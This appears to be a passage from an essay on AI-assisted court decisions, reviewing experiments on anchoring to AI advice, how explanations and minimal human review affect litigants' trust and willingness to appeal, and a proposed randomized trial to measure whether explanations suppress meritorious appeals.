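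### Evidence for and against

A tool could also present evidence without recommending anything. Miller (2023) proposed this as "evaluative AI", in which the software sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer and the person decides. For the delayed flight, it might list the weather report as a point for the airline and the other planes' departures as a point for the passenger, each with a link to the page.

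Fok and Weld suggest that giving a judge evidence on both sides might reduce anchoring, because she doesn't start from one answer. It would also remove the extra work that makes her reluctant to depart from a finished draft. A version of their maze example shows why she would need evidence on both sides. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route drawn to one of them doesn't settle it, but the shortest routes to all three would. Their suggestion is a conjecture, not an experimental result.

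When a language model lists arguments for each side instead of making a recommendation, the judge has to read and think more, which loses much of the time a recommendation would save. The list may also make a weak case look as strong as a good one, because the model can usually find something to say for either side. If the model leaves out the best argument, the judge may still overlook it.

In a contested hearing, the lawyers already present both sides, so the software would add little. It could be more useful in default cases, where nobody speaks for the defendant. Even a list of possible objections to the claim would give the clerk something to check. For risk scores, the software could collect facts that suggest the defendant will or won't miss a court date, but the judge still couldn't verify the prediction.

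### Working against the clock

Most of these designs take time that courts often lack. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a time limit for half the images.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for genetic testing. The 7% includes assessments where the advice was good, so the rate was higher among those where it was wrong.

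Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. It also strengthened anchoring, drawing the experts' final estimates closer to the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A judge's confidence in a decision made with a score is therefore poor evidence that she resisted the score's influence.

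The task is more like reading a risk score than checking a debt file. An expert doesn't have time to count every cell, and a judge can't verify a prediction at a bail hearing, so both must decide how far to trust a number. A clerk checking a debt file can work faster if she has a citation, but only if the court gives her enough time to look up the page.

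## How explanations affect parties' trust and willingness to appeal

When a judge follows wrong advice, a higher court can correct the decision, but usually only if the losing party appeals. An explanation can give that party grounds for an appeal or persuade them that an appeal isn't worth making. Researchers have mostly measured whether explanations make people more accepting of a decision, not whether they help people find mistakes.

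### An unfavourable ruling with an explanation

In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin (UCD) and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. A press release, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

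| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable ("cognitive trust") | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process ("affective trust") | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The explanations had a considerable effect, but people who lost and received an explanation still had an average intention to appeal above 4, the middle of the scale.

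Describing how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining the particular recommendation. A general description may show that a system is usually reliable, which is some reason not to appeal. But it can't show a defendant that his record contains a wrong entry, so it might discourage him from appealing even when he has strong grounds.

The press release doesn't mention any version of the experiment in which the ruling was wrong. If there was none, the results show that explanations make people less inclined to appeal, but not whether the appeals they discourage have merit.

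### Reasons that contain almost no information

An experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn found that even a reason with little content can have some effect. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three letters in which a public authority rejected a request. An asylum seeker wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. An official had signed the decision in some letters, while in others the authority stated that it was fully automated.

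Each participant saw only one kind of reason. They rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a letter that gave none:

| Reason | In the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority applied "the applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
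| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and cause | The same rule, and the chosen centres have no free place | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Rule and counterfactual | The same rule, and the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Reasons about the individual case worked best, especially for automated decisions. Without any reason, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points below human ones. When the explanation gave a cause or a counterfactual, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points, and in the university case it almost disappeared. German law nevertheless lets authorities leave out the reasons for some automated decisions.

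The empty reason is more troubling because it gave the applicant nothing to check, yet for human decisions it had nearly half the effect of stating the cause. In the university case, people rated a human decision with an empty reason as fairer than one with the general rule, and about as fair as one with individual reasons. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule in that letter may have been too long. They also point out that an authority that refers to regulations is at least claiming that it did not act arbitrarily, but an authority that had made a mistake could write the same sentence.

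A claim that a decision is understandable can also make it seem fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans. In the first, participants read about a man who failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case.

The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was understandable. In the understandable version, participants read that the decision-maker had used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor mattered. In the other version, they read that the process was too complex to describe simply.

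| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decided instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John had a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning was understandable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

These are changes in ratings of the procedure's fairness, again on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, a hearing and understandable reasoning together raised the rating by about as much as the algorithm lowered it. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the unpopularity of algorithms in this way.

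But participants never saw the flowchart. Their ratings rose because they read that John *could* check the reasoning, though neither he nor they had done so. This may be reasonable, since a process open to inspection is better than a closed one even for people who don't inspect it. It still means a court could get much of the benefit from an explanation that nobody reads, even one with a mistake.

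### When a judge hardly reviews the advice

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of human review in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. They also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief (University of Hong Kong, 2026).

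People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed that gap, even when the review was minimal. A smaller experiment by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, had a similar result. Its 264 participants rated AI decisions as significantly less fair than human ones, but rated joint human-AI decisions much like human ones.

Wrong advice is most likely to go unnoticed when the review is brief. If a clerk accepts a recommendation without opening the file, the party therefore has more reason than usual to appeal. The experiments suggest that people may not see it that way, even when they know the review was brief, and real litigants often won't know how long the judge spent on their case. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that token human oversight can make a faulty algorithmic process seem legitimate.

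Human review removed the whole gap between human and algorithm among White participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the combined procedure as less fair than White participants did. ACLE (2025), a research centre in Amsterdam, summarised an earlier version of the study for a seminar. In that version, which had only one experiment and more than 4,800 observations, the gap was smaller among Black participants to begin with.

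One possible explanation is that Black participants had less confidence in human judges, so they saw less loss in replacing a judge with an algorithm and less protection in having a judge review the algorithm. The published summaries don't report a test of this. If these doubts carry over to real cases, the people least reassured by human review may be the most likely to appeal. Appeal courts would then see a skewed sample of the tool's mistakes, with too few from people who trusted the judge to catch them.

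### Respect or reassurance?

The more favourable of two readings of these results is that losing parties accept a decision more readily when it is explained because they are being treated as people who are owed an explanation. In the Dublin study, feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision affecting them.

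On this reading, fewer appeals can be a good thing, because appeals take time and money and many people who lose have no grounds for one. A tenant who learns that the court counted her rent payments correctly may be glad to avoid months of further argument. This reading also fits the Max Planck result that people rated individual reasons as fairer than empty ones, which suggests that the content of a reason matters to them.

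On an unfavourable reading, explanations reassure people whether or not the decision is sound. The best evidence for this is that the empty reason raised fairness ratings even though it did not explain how the authority had applied its rules to the case. The effect of a minimal review also supports this reading.

The Dublin figure for respect is consistent with both readings, because a court can explain a wrong ruling as courteously as a right one and the recipient may feel just as respected. The figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could randomly choose who got an explanation but not who felt respected. People who already trusted the process may have been more likely to say that the court had respected them.

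In the 2022 experiments with John Smith, participants' preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. So people do seem to care whether a court gets things right. But participants could judge accuracy only from the description of the judge or algorithm, much as a litigant may have only the court's own account of its software.

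Both readings are probably true to some extent. Given the empty letters, it seems hard to deny that explanations can reassure people without telling them anything of substance. Nobody has shown how often such reassurance would stop a person with good grounds from appealing.

### Which appeals disappear

To separate the two readings, researchers would have to measure whether explanations reduce appeals against wrong rulings as much as appeals against right ones. They can't tell this from the total number of appeals. For example, suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 800 right and 200 wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds.

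| | No explanation | Explanation that only reassures | Explanation that reveals mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings (of 800) | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings (of 200) | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| All appeals | 360 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong rulings left standing | 80 | 120 | 40 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a third, but one leaves 40 more people with a wrong ruling than before, while the other leaves 40 fewer. A court that measured only appeals, or only parties' trust in it, might think the two were equally good.

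An online experiment could test this quite cheaply. Participants would imagine being the 22-year-old in the earlier example, who has no convictions. Half would receive a ruling based on his correct record, and half a ruling based on the other man's conviction. In each half, some would get no explanation, some a general description of the software, and some a list of the entries it had used. The list should reduce appeals when the record is correct and increase them when it is wrong. If the general description reduced appeals equally in both cases, it would be reassuring people without helping them notice errors.

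The researchers should also include misleading explanations, such as a feature attribution that gives the false conviction 0 points. None of the experiments described here appears to have compared true explanations with false ones.

A court could run a similar test on real cases by choosing at random which parties receive an explanation automatically. It would not need to know which rulings were wrong, because with enough cases both groups would have about the same number of wrong rulings. The court could then compare the number of *successful* appeals. In the example, that number is 120 without an explanation, 80 with the reassuring explanation and 160 with the one that reveals mistakes.

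The success rate would be a worse measure than the number of successful appeals. If an explanation reduced appeals against right rulings from 240 to 100 and appeals against wrong ones from 120 to 100, the success rate would rise from 33% to 50%, although 20 more wrong rulings would stand. Higher courts don't recognise every mistake, but the number of successful appeals better reflects how many wrong rulings are corrected, and courts already record it.

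The court would have to protect everyone's legal rights during such a randomized trial. It could give an explanation to anyone who asked, and randomize only who receives one without asking. It might also want someone else to design the explanations, because a court that dislikes appeals has a reason to prefer the most reassuring version.

### Imagined cases and real litigants

Participants in all these experiments were members of the public responding to imaginary decisions. Only the Dublin study included a question about appeals, and its participants rated their willingness on a scale without having to pay a fee or meet a deadline, so people may be less willing to appeal than they say. On the other hand, someone in jail has a much stronger motive to appeal than someone who imagines being there for a few minutes.

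Lawyers could also change how an explanation affects trust and the decision to appeal. A defence lawyer is likely to judge an explanation by whether it contains grounds for an appeal, and an empty one might make her suspicious, though her client could find it reasonable. But knowledge alone may not make people more critical. In the Max Planck experiment, participants who said they knew more about a procedure rated its decisions as fairer.

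The results are therefore probably a better guide to how people without lawyers would react, such as many defendants in debt cases. Even their situation differs from the experiments, because participants got explanations automatically, while most legal rights to an explanation depend on a request. People who ask for one may already suspect a mistake, and a general description of the software might not satisfy them so easily. Those who never ask will get neither the reassurance nor the information needed to appeal.
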